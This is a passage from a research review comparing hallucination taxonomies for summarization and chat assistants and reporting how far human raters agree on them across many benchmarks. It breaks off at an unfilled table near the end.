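The κ of 0.81 is weak evidence that raters can recognize intrinsic hallucinations, because these made up only 1.9% of the entities in the full dataset. If the raters had disagreed about every one of them, κ would have fallen by only about 0.04.

### The same summary in two datasets

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* combines nine datasets into the AggreFact benchmark and lists κ values for six of them. Two of them have not come up yet: a dataset that Alex Wang and colleagues published in 2020, and SummEval, in which raters scored summaries on a five-point scale.

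| Dataset | Raters | Unit | Labels available to raters | κ listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | Consistent, inconsistent | 0.34 (BBC), 0.51 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| Cao and Wang | 2 experts | Word | Intrinsic, extrinsic, world knowledge, correct | 0.35 (BBC), 0.45 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | Seven error types, other, no error | 0.53 |
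| SummEval | 5 crowd workers and 3 authors | Summary | Five-point scale | 0.70 |
| Maynez and colleagues | 3 trained raters | Span | Intrinsic, extrinsic | 0.80 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2 authors and 3 graduate students | Entity | Four labels | 0.81 |

The entries in the last two columns of a row do not always belong together. The values for FRANK and Maynez's dataset match those in *SummaC*, which reduces both datasets to "consistent" and "inconsistent". A reader could easily mistake 0.80 for the agreement on intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

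Three papers report different agreement values for the FRANK labels. Pagnoni and colleagues report 0.58, *SummaC* reports 0.53, and *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.63. With thousands of sentences and no missing ratings, α and Fleiss's κ are almost identical, so the choice of coefficient cannot explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.63. The researchers must have selected or combined the labels differently.

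AggreFact lists no κ for the other three datasets. According to *SummaC*, the creators of one, FactCC, labelled the summaries themselves because crowd workers had agreed too little. The table therefore omits at least one case of poor agreement.

AggreFact also made it possible to compare labels from different research teams. FRANK and Maynez's dataset share some summaries of BBC articles, and 98 of these were labelled consistent in one dataset and inconsistent in the other. FRANK has only 1,000 summaries of BBC articles, so the two teams disagreed on at least 9.8% of the summaries they shared. The AggreFact researchers settled these cases by their own judgement.

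The teams also differed on error types. After the AggreFact researchers converted both sets of labels to a common scheme, the mix of error types in the same systems' summaries looked very different. Some of the difference comes from the conversion. For example, the researchers converted FRANK's entity errors to extrinsic errors, but found that these could be either intrinsic or extrinsic. They also inspected 30 inconsistent summaries from each of three datasets, and in several cases they would have swapped the original intrinsic and extrinsic labels. A κ from a single team doesn't measure such differences, because all of that team's raters follow the same guidelines.

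### Summaries by large language models

Most of these datasets cover systems that are now outdated. Lee and colleagues collected 2,025 summaries by nine newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The source texts covered nine domains, from news to science fiction, and the researchers chose texts that seemed likely to trigger hallucinations. Three crowd workers judged whether each of 8,133 sentences contained a factual error.

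α averaged 0.60. It was between 0.63 and 0.78 in the four domains with short texts, and between 0.42 and 0.65 in the five with long texts. Medical papers had the lowest value. Length is not the only difference, since the long texts were often more specialized too.

The raters used an interface that highlighted the source sentences most similar to the summary sentence and displayed Claude 2.1's verdict with a one-sentence reason. Lee and colleagues tested how much this help affected agreement. With highlighting alone, α was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when raters also saw the model's verdict and to 0.63 when they saw the reason as well.

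The model may have drawn the raters' attention to errors they would otherwise have missed. But raters who have seen the same verdict are no longer independent, and some of their agreement may be agreement with the model. Lee and colleagues respond that the raters did not accept the model's verdicts blindly, because they rejected about 19% of the errors it flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it passed. But raters merely inclined to trust the model could have produced the same figures. The α of 0.28 is therefore closer to what independent crowd workers would achieve on these texts.

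Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, hired two linguists to check summaries of news, two attorneys for US legislative bills and two doctors for medical papers. Each pair of experts checked GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL summaries of 50 documents. They first marked the inconsistent sentences and then chose an error category for each. The main text reports only raw agreement on whole summaries, which was 0.80 for news, 0.72 for law and 0.85 for medicine. The κ values, given in an appendix, are much lower. The table gives the values for sentences. Its last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that both experts marked about the same number of sentences.

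| | News | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Chance agreement | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Share of one expert's marked sentences that the other also marked | about 70% | about 30% | about 15% |

Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low κ values mainly to the rarity of errors. This is plausible for medicine, where each doctor marked only about 16 of some 400 sentences and the two agreed on two or three of them. With so few cases, the κ of 0.11 is very imprecise. Rarity does not explain the result for law, however. Chance agreement was almost the same for law as for news, so errors were about equally common in both, but the attorneys disagreed more than twice as often as the linguists.

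In the news results, raw agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.86 and κ from 0.65 to 0.45 when agreement also required the same category. If the 0.86 includes sentences that neither linguist marked, as its size suggests, the two chose different categories for roughly half of the sentences they both marked. Some of these disagreements may be about whether an addition was true, since true, outdated and false additions had separate categories.

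Other disagreements arose because a sentence can contain more than one error. One summary stated that a book by "Jeffrey Silberman" had won a prize for the best book in the English language. One linguist chose "intrinsic" and objected to "in the English language". The other chose "extrinsic" because the article does not give Silberman's first name. The two labels count as a disagreement about type, although the raters were judging different words. The first linguist also commented that the article did not mention the phrase, which would be a reason to call it extrinsic under the original definitions.

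For summaries of conversations, *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) reports an F1 of 67% between two linguists who marked inconsistent spans. The paper calls this "substantial", but that word comes from a scale for κ, not F1. One author, a linguist, then assigned the error types alone, so there is no agreement figure for the types.

### What explains the spread?

Within a study, raters usually agree less when the categories are finer. With finer categories, κ fell from 0.58 to 0.39 in FRANK and from 0.65 to 0.45 for the news experts. In *FaithBench* (2024), another dataset of summaries by language models, α fell from 0.68 to 0.58 when a "questionable" category was added to the two clearer ones. Across studies, however, the number of labels does little to predict agreement. Wang's crowd workers had two labels and reached only 0.34 on summaries of BBC articles, while the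 raters of entities had four and reached 0.81.

Careless or untrained raters can ruin a dataset. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked error spans, but only 24% of them passed the attention checks. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked spans, slightly over half contained no error. But professional expertise does not guarantee agreement. The attorneys' κ was 0.17, and Cao and Wang's experienced raters reached 0.35. Practice with the particular rules may matter more. Maynez's raters had completed two pilot studies, and the raters of entities included people who had designed the study. The importance of practice remains a guess, though, because none of these experiments gave the same summaries to trained and untrained groups.

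Prevalence distorts individual comparisons but does not explain the overall pattern. *SummaC* reports that 10% of the summaries in Maynez's dataset and 91% of those in SummEval are consistent. If prevalence explained the pattern, these two lopsided datasets would have the lower κ values, but they have 0.80 and 0.70. FRANK, with 33% consistent summaries, has 0.53, and Falke's dataset, which is almost evenly split, has 0.65.

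The unit clearly affects agreement, but smaller units do not always raise or lower it. Raters who found the spans themselves reached 0.35 in one study and about 0.7 in another. Maynez and colleagues also had raters mark repeated and incoherent passages in the systems' summaries, with κ between 0.84 and 0.94. Raters can therefore choose spans and still agree closely when the fault is visible in the summary itself. To find a hallucination, they also have to search the article and decide how much it implies.

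Agreement probably also depends heavily on how clear the errors are. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, researchers edited model outputs to introduce hallucinations. Two native speakers per language compared each edited version with the original and were told to label a hallucination only if the error was clear. Their κ averaged 0.83. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, reports κ values by type, from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for invented events and three other types. Its raters worked with pairs of summaries, a format chosen partly to filter out ambiguous or subjective cases. People can evidently tell many error types apart when the errors are clear and they have a second version to compare. But a rater who checks a new summary has only the source, and nobody has removed the ambiguous cases.

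## How were the categories carried over to chat assistants?

A rater who checks a summary can compare it with the original article. A chat assistant may receive only a question and answer it from what it learned in training. In other cases, it may also have a long conversation, a document the user pasted in, or web pages that a search tool retrieved. The summarization categories don't specify which of these, if any, counts as the source. If none does, no statement can be an intrinsic hallucination, because there is no source to contradict, and every statement, true or false, is extrinsic.

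Since 2023, researchers have compared outputs with the user's input, the assistant's earlier statements, world knowledge or the model's training data instead of a source text. Some gave the resulting categories new names, while others kept "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meaning again.

### Input, earlier output and world knowledge

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sorted errors by what the answer conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's instruction or from the text the user supplied. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill, and the model calls the friend Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier output. For instance, an answer about the head of the NBA first names Adam Silver, then calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor.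 A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts world knowledge, as when the model gives the wrong name for the mother of a medieval Portuguese king.

These categories include more than conflicts. In the 2025 journal version of the survey, Zhang and colleagues describe giving a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. They class the answer as input-conflicting, although the paragraphs do not contradict it and Ji's group would call it extrinsic.

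The journal version also counts all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many people would exempt some of it, such as an idea for a research paper, but they wanted a clear standard. The standard is less clear in use, because whether a rater can verify a claim depends on where and how long the rater looks. Zhang and colleagues also note that there is no single authoritative reference for world knowledge and that it is difficult to choose a reference for a given question.

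Later work uses "context" differently. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) lists the same three types but defines a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts information from the user. Zhang's group would call that input-conflicting.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided hallucinations into two main groups, factuality and faithfulness. They argued that the older categories were too task-specific for assistants, which answer open-ended questions, follow instructions and mostly make factual errors. (The 2021 survey of summarization errors by Huang and colleagues has a different first author.)

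| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question. |
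| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A retrieved text says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region, and the summary says it rises in mountain ranges. |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model simplifies an equation to 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. |

Huang and colleagues divide factual contradictions into wrong entities, such as naming Edison as the telephone's inventor, and wrong relations, such as saying he invented the light bulb when he improved existing designs. They divide fabrications into unverifiable claims and overclaims. Their example of an overclaim is that the Eiffel Tower is widely regarded as the start of green architecture.

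"Faithfulness" here covers more than support from a source. The answer to the translation request is true and contradicts no document, but it counts as unfaithful because it ignores the instruction. The groups also overlap. The answer x = 3 is false and contradicts the step before it, so a rater could reasonably choose either group.

*Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Huang's faithfulness group merges Zhang's input-conflicting and context-conflicting types and adds logical errors. The two-group scheme is still used, for example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of several kinds of large AI model.

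### Training data as the reference

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, returned to the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined both. An intrinsic hallucination is now inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data. Three of the researchers, including Ji, had also worked on the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues.

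In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues count content as intrinsic if the input contradicts it or doesn't support it. Many unsupported additions that the 2022 survey would call extrinsic, such as an invented detail in a summary, can therefore be intrinsic in HalluLens. But its definition of "extrinsic" also mentions content that the input neither supports nor refutes, so a detail missing from both the input and the training data fits both categories.

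They object that Zhang's and Huang's surveys conflate hallucination with factuality. In their view, an answer is a hallucination if it doesn't match the information the model had, whether in training or in the input, while factuality is whether the answer is true. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. By December 2024 this was false, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but the answer matches the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. A true answer can still be an intrinsic hallucination, for instance if the model says Paris when the document it was asked about places the 2024 Games on Mars. Zhang's and Huang's groups would count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination because it is a factual error.

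The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but doesn't add to its knowledge. Bang and colleagues tested models from 2024 on short factual questions. Llama 3.1 405B did better on hallucination than GPT-4o, getting 27% of its attempted answers wrong compared with 45%. But it declined to answer 57% of the questions and got only 32% of all questions right, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

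A rater cannot apply the training-data definition directly, because developers rarely publish their training data and no rater could search trillions of words for a passage that supports a claim. Bang and colleagues say that support from any part of the data is enough, so one mistaken web page could make a false claim count as a factual error instead of a hallucination. Two models could give identical false answers and need different labels because only one had trained on that page.

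The benchmark therefore uses stand-ins for the training data:

- **Short questions.** A language model writes 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that most models have trained on Wikipedia. Wrong and unverifiable answers both count as extrinsic hallucinations.
- **Long answers.** A program splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues deliberately avoid a wider web search because it could bring in facts newer than the training data.
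- **Invented things.** The questions ask about things that do not exist, such as "Penapis lusitanica", a mixture of real animal names, or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model fails if it describes them as real.

The two Wikipedia tasks measure disagreement with Wikipedia, so they test factuality against a fixed reference. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia but repeats another page in the training data fails the test, although it is not a hallucination by the benchmark's own definition. Bang and colleagues also found that SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark with about 80% of its questions drawn from Wikipedia, ranks models in much the same order as their short questions do. They suggest it could serve as a proxy if researchers reinterpret its scores. In practice, the two kinds of benchmark seem to differ mainly in which questions they include and how they treat refusals. The questions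 about invented things fit the definition more closely, because a model is unlikely to have read about something researchers have just made up.

Hajji and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination by the training data but credit that definition to the 2022 survey, which instead defines it by the source. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, calls a statement a "factual hallucination" if no training example supports it, even when the statement is true. This is close to HalluLens's criterion for "extrinsic", but the word "factual" suggests that the category depends on whether the statement is true.

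*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tests what a model can recall rather than what was in its training data. Researchers ask the same question in about ten different wordings. If the model answers any version correctly, they conclude that it had access to the knowledge but failed to use it consistently. In their survey of 24 researchers who had written hallucination papers, 19 ranked the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it as the most important dimension of hallucination. But a rater who sees only one saved answer cannot make this distinction, because it depends on how the model answers the other versions.

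### Categories that depend on the task

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided Huang's two groups into 11 types. They used the scheme to train models that detect and correct hallucinations.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness: instructions | Wrong kind of task; unmet requirement, such as length or tone |
| Faithfulness: input | Contradiction with the input; baseless information; omission |
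| Faithfulness: output | Self-contradiction; incoherent structure |
| Factuality: contradiction | Error in recalling a single fact; error in combining or interpreting facts |
| Factuality: fabrication | Invented entity; invented claim about a real entity |

Which types apply depends on what the user asked for. "Baseless information", for example, is an error only when the task requires the model to stick to the input, as in a summary or a paraphrase. Someone who asks for a story or a long explanation wants new material. Raters therefore have to agree on the kind of task before they label errors.

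The published agreement figure does not show whether raters can tell the 11 types apart. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen type into correct outputs, and two of them independently checked whether each error fitted its intended type and met some further criteria. They agreed on 80.56% of the items. Accepting or rejecting a proposed label is easier than choosing from 11, but even so, agreement corrected for chance (κ) may have been modest. About 66% of the items passed. If those are the items both raters accepted, and if each rater rejected about the same number overall, κ was roughly 0.47. Xu and colleagues then edited or discarded the items that failed, so the finished dataset probably contains fewer borderline cases than real output does.

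In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined the terms differently for questions that a model answers from a source. They use "intrinsic" for errors of interpretation or reasoning between the prompt, the source and the answer. Like the original definition from 2020, this leaves raters to guess how the error arose. They use "extrinsic" for additions that a reader could not directly infer from the source, which is close to the original sense. They note that other researchers use the terms differently, but they do not try to resolve the difference.

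### One wrong year, many labels

A single error can show how far the schemes differ. Suppose a user asks when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the assistant says 2021 when the correct answer is 2019. The assistant might have no source, or it might have retrieved a page that gives the right year.

| Scheme | No source | Retrieved page says 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic, but so is the correct answer | Extrinsic, or intrinsic if the assistant took "2021" from elsewhere on the page |
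| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic, but so is the correct answer | Intrinsic |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fact-conflicting | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting |
| Huang and colleagues (2023) | Factual contradiction | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction |
| Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic, unless the training data supports 2021 | Intrinsic |
| Xu and colleagues | Factual recall error | Contradiction with the input and factual recall error |
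| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination, if the reference is the real world | Hallucination, if the reference is the page |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Not covered | Intrinsic if the assistant misread the page, extrinsic if it added the year from elsewhere |

When there is no source, Ji's and Bang's groups would usually both label a wrong year "extrinsic", but for different reasons. Under Ji's definition, the correct year would also be extrinsic, because there is no source to support it.

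The same sentence gets a different label in most of the schemes when the assistant has retrieved the page. An assistant with a search tool could therefore show a different mix of hallucination types from one without, even if both got the same facts wrong. Raters also need to know what the assistant retrieved. If they see only the question and answer, they will use the left column instead of the right.

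Three of the schemes allow two labels in the right column. If raters may choose only one, they need a rule for which takes precedence. Otherwise, one rater may choose "context inconsistency" and another "factual contradiction", even though both applied Huang's definitions correctly.

If the page wrongly says 2021 and the assistant repeats it, the schemes differ on whether the answer is a hallucination. Zhang's and Huang's groups would count it as a factual error. Bang's group would not call it a hallucination, because the input supports it. For Liu's group, it depends on whether the page or the real world takes precedence.

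The choice of reference matters even for a simple date. The question names the FDA because other regulators approved Ebola vaccines at other times. China, for example, approved one in 2017, so the answer to "When was the first Ebola vaccine approved?" depends on where.

### One definition or several?

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) examined 103 papers for *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* and found no agreement on what "hallucination" means. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the audit also found that the share of papers explicitly defining the term had been falling since 2021. About 40% of the researchers surveyed for the audit preferred the word "fabrication". Changing the name alone would not help much, since raters would still need to know what to check a text against.

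The main argument for a shared definition is that it would let researchers compare models and tasks. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for a harmonized scheme for this reason. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures, and whether the improvement would carry over to another setting. A model could become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate in answering factual questions, and a single "hallucination rate" would not show this.

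One argument against a common definition is that different tasks need different standards. Ji and colleagues noted in 2022 that the criteria for hallucination vary between tasks, and the HAD scheme's categories account for this. A detail that ruins a summary may be what the user wanted in a story. Liu and colleagues also discuss the objection that a common definition is unnecessary because engineers have made progress on each task separately. They reply that a common framework helps explain why a remedy works on one task and fails on another. For instance, retrieval helps greatly when the facts are in external documents but little when a model has to track the state of a running program.

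Their proposal is a compromise between the two positions. Every evaluation has to state its reference, but the designers choose one that suits the task. For a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the official record, which the model is not given. For an assistant that operates a web browser, the reference is the code of the current page, and the assistant hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist.

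Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no complete reference exists for open-ended questions. They recommend using a limited reference with a fixed date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. Raters would then judge whether an answer agrees with that reference, which is easier than judging whether it is true. However, a correct answer can fail if the reference is wrong or out of date. Designers still have to decide how to divide an answer into claims and what to do when sources disagree.

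The framework also leaves out some errors that other schemes include. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the assistant retrieves a page that says the country is fictional and has no real capital. The assistant still names a capital and gives a population of two million. Liu and colleagues count the capital as a hallucination but label the population "unknown", because the page doesn't mention it. In HalluLens's task on invented things, an assistant would fail just by describing such a country as real.

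In rating studies, a shared way of stating the criterion is easier to justify than a shared list of types. Two teams can reasonably use different references for summaries and medical questions, as long as each tells its raters and readers which reference it uses.

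## How well do raters agree on labels for chat assistants' answers?

Agreement between raters varies a lot with what they have to check an assistant's answer against. In some studies they had only a search engine. In others they had the documents the assistant worked from, the correct answer, or an error-free version of the same text. Across these studies, two raters agreed on whether a sentence, claim or answer contained an error in about 75% to 99% of cases. They usually agreed less on the type of error, and in part of one study their agreement on type was close to chance.

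### Answers without a source

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduced FAVABench, a dataset of answers that ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave to 200 questions and instructions. The paper counts any factual error or unverified statement as a hallucination, judged against what a web search finds. The raters were twenty students, half undergraduates and half graduate students in language technology, who received 45 minutes of training. Two students marked the errors in each answer and assigned each error one of six types.

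| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A single name, date or similar detail | Messi was born on June 12 (it was June 24) |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the football club PSG |
| Sentence | The whole statement contradicts the evidence | Messi was never captain of Argentina |
| Invented | The statement is about something that does not exist | Messi is known for his "airplane kick" |
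| Subjective | An opinion that not everyone shares | Messi is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim that a search neither supports nor contradicts | Messi likes to sing for his family |

Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement between the students on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. They write that they used Cohen's κ, but they give percentages. If 75.1% is raw agreement, κ would be about 0.50 with errors in half the sentences and about 0.22 with errors in a fifth. If the percentages are κ values multiplied by 100, the students agreed much more closely.

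If the two figures are raw agreement over all sentences, both students found an error but chose different types in 14.8% of sentences. If each student marked errors in half the sentences, they disagreed about the type in roughly 40% of the sentences that both had marked. That share would be higher if they marked fewer.

The paper also gives two very different counts of error types. In the main text, entity errors make up 48.3% of all errors, and unverifiable statements make up between 6% and 10% for each model. In an appendix, the shares are 28.4% and 40.3%. The appendix may describe an earlier batch of labels, since the team left earlier batches out of its evaluation. If so, the share labeled "unverifiable" changed at least fourfold between batches.

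Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *PFME* that the scheme is subjective and lacks standard criteria, especially for invented, subjective and unverifiable statements. Some of the FAVABench labels support this objection. One answer listed cricket grounds in Afghanistan, including "Mis Ainak Cricket Ground", which was labelled "invented". A rater who searched for the ground and found nothing could just as well have chosen "unverifiable", because the two types differ only in whether the rater concludes that the ground does not exist. The instructions told raters to list the ten web pages they had looked at before choosing "unverifiable", but raters still had to decide whether finding nothing meant that the thing did not exist.

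Deng and colleagues propose that raters instead ask first whether evidence can settle the statement, and then whether a small edit would correct it. For entity and relation errors, the answer to both questions is yes. A contradictory statement (Mishra's "sentence" type) is one that evidence refutes but a small edit can't fix. The other three types cover statements that evidence can't settle. They add that a "subjective" statement must express the model's own opinion, and they list some signs of this, such as superlatives and emotional adjectives.

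These criteria would change some labels. The sentence about Messi's captaincy would no longer be a "sentence" error, because deleting "never" corrects it. An answer in FAVABench labeled "subjective" stated that the most luxurious airline within the continental United States "is generally regarded as JetBlue Airways". Under the new rule it arguably isn't subjective, because it attributes the opinion to other people.

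But the criteria also overlap. Deng and colleagues define "invented" as a kind of unverifiable statement, yet they include statements that violate historical facts, which evidence can refute. Their example is the claim that Italo Calvino wrote a novel called *Iron Hammer and Water*. A complete list of Calvino's novels would refute that, making it a contradictory statement. They used the criteria to build an automatic editor and tested its error detection on 500 examples from the machine-written training data that Mishra's group had produced. That test doesn't measure whether two people using the criteria would agree more often.

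*FActScore* (2023) avoids most of these borderline cases by having raters check biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, explains that biographies contain little that is subjective or vague and that Wikipedia covers them well enough to serve as the reference. A language model split each biography into short claims, and human experts corrected the result, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test then labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant".

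Two fact-checkers labelled the same claims in 10% of the tasks. They agreed on 96% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Agreement of 88% would give a κ of 0.76 if the two labels were equally common, and roughly 0.6 if one label covered 80% of the claims. These figures don't measure agreement on types of hallucination, because the label "not supported" covers wrong details, invented things and claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

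Agreement can be higher still when raters start from a reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two raters labelled 300 of the 900 answers, and κ was 0.81. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), κ was between 0.94 and 0.98 for the 17 models.

Rawte and colleagues used a scheme with more labels. They had 15 language models write passages from New York Times tweets and from false claims in a PolitiFact dataset. Raters sorted the errors into six categories: wrong numbers, wrongly expanded acronyms, invented people, invented quotations, wrong places, and events from different periods mixed together. The raters also graded the degree of each error and labelled each sentence's "orientation", the term used in the rating instructions, as intrinsic, extrinsic or not hallucinated.

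"Intrinsic" has yet another meaning here. If the prompt is true, an intrinsic hallucination is a correct answer with something extra, such as that Paris is the world's fashion capital. An extrinsic hallucination is factually wrong, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened on the centenary of the "European Civil War". If the prompt is false, the two types differ in how detailed and persuasive the made-up story is.

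| | κ, New York Times | α, New York Times | κ, PolitiFact | α, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Category | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Degree | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

These values are high given the number of labels, but they come from three graduate students who rated 10% of the items. Crowd workers labelled the full dataset, and the table does not show how well they agreed. The κ and α values are also hard to reconcile, because they should be almost identical but differ by as much as 0.085 for orientation and category.

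For the PolitiFact passages, raters agreed more on the category than on orientation. Two raters who disagree about whether a sentence is hallucinated will disagree on both labels, so the additional disagreement on orientation is probably about whether the hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic. A rater can see that an error involves a number or a quotation, but has to judge whether a story is persuasive. Degree had the lowest agreement, which Rawte and colleagues attribute to raters' different impressions of how much of a sentence was hallucinated.

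### Answers with a source

In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) collected about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems, each of which had a short text to draw on. In a pilot study, they tried having raters distinguish replies that contradicted the text, replies that were relevant but not fully supported, and replies that were off topic. They dropped these distinctions because the boundaries were "difficult to define and annotate". The first two groups are close to "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in the narrower sense.

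The final scheme has three labels. A reply is "fully attributable" if the text supports all of it and "not attributable" if any part lacks support, even if that part is true. "Generic" covers replies such as "I don't know about that", which contain nothing to check. Three raters labelled each reply after two training rounds with feedback, and α was 0.7. About 70% of the replies were not attributable, 24% were fully attributable and 6% were generic, so an α of 0.7 means that pairs of raters chose the same label about 87% of the time.

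*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) kept the types and divided them further. Its 17,790 responses came from six models, including GPT-4. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data, and summarized news. Raters marked spans and chose one of four types for each. A conflict with the source is "evident" if it is easy to verify, such as a wrong number, and "subtle" if a word with different implications changes the meaning. Baseless information is "evident" if the model made up a detail and "subtle" if it added an inference or a sentiment.

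The raters had degrees in English, communications or related fields and worked for a professional annotation company. Two raters labelled each response, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Since 43.1% of the responses in the finished dataset contain a hallucination, the agreement on responses corresponds to a κ of about 0.83. It is unclear whether two spans counted as a match if their types differed, so neither percentage shows how reliably raters can tell evident hallucinations from subtle ones.

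An example from the dataset suggests that evident and subtle conflicts are hard to tell apart. A source says that 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy "to get good pictures" and that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The label is "evident conflict", presumably because the numbers are wrong for the best pictures. But the model copied the range from the source and only replaced "good" with "best", which also fits the definition of a subtle conflict.

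Niu and colleagues set rules to settle some recurring disputes. An addition that may well be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards, counts as a hallucination but gets an extra tag so that users of the dataset can exclude it. If a data field is blank and the model writes "no", the error is labeled "evident baseless information" and also gets a tag. Rules like these should raise agreement without making the cases less debatable.

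Two raters can also agree because both missed the same error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a revised set and finds 1,546 cases that differ. In 676 of them, the original raters had marked nothing. The revision added 3,540 spans, most of them unsupported generalizations, mistakes with numbers or logic, and inferences that the model had stated as fact. In one case, the source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". That is clearly an error, though whether some of the generalizations count as errors may be a matter of opinion.

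*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives more direct evidence that raters share mistakes. Its raters labelled sentences "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary". After two rounds of training, a single rater was correct about 77% of the time, and a label on which two raters agreed was correct 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, agreed labels would have been correct about 92% of the time with two categories, and more often with four. The difference is small, but it suggests that both raters tended to mislabel the same sentences.

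Agreement was lowest for the hotel highlights in *Real-World Summarization*, which are short promotional texts that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. Two crowd workers marked the errors in each highlight as "incorrect" for contradicting the description, "misleading" for taking information out of context, or "non-checkable" for adding information that the description did not contain. The original definition of "intrinsic" covers both contradictions and distortions of the source, which these labels separate.

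| | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 if the spans overlap | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| F1 if the type must match too | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Approximate share of overlapping marks with the same type | 59% | 37% |

The last row is the ratio of the other two. With three types, two people choosing at random would match at least a third of the time, so the workers hardly agreed on type for shorter descriptions. Most of them had failed the attention checks, so this result is weak evidence about careful raters. An earlier exercise with 120 highlights used only people who had passed a check, about 20 per highlight, and they still often disagreed about whether there was a hallucination. The researchers kept the percentage who had found one instead of forcing a majority label.

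### Errors inserted on purpose

Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, started from correct sentences instead. They extracted facts from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish and had GPT-4 insert an error of a randomly chosen type. They used only three of the types from FAVABench (entity, relation and sentence) and left out the three that Deng and colleagues consider poorly defined. Two native speakers per language then labelled each pair of original and edited sentences without knowing which type GPT-4 had been told to insert. They could also label a pair 0 if the edit had introduced no hallucination or was ungrammatical.

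Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, extended the method to answers to questions and summaries of dialogues, and added Hindi.

| Cohen's κ | HalluVerse25 | Halluverse-M3 (average of both tasks) |
|---|---|---|
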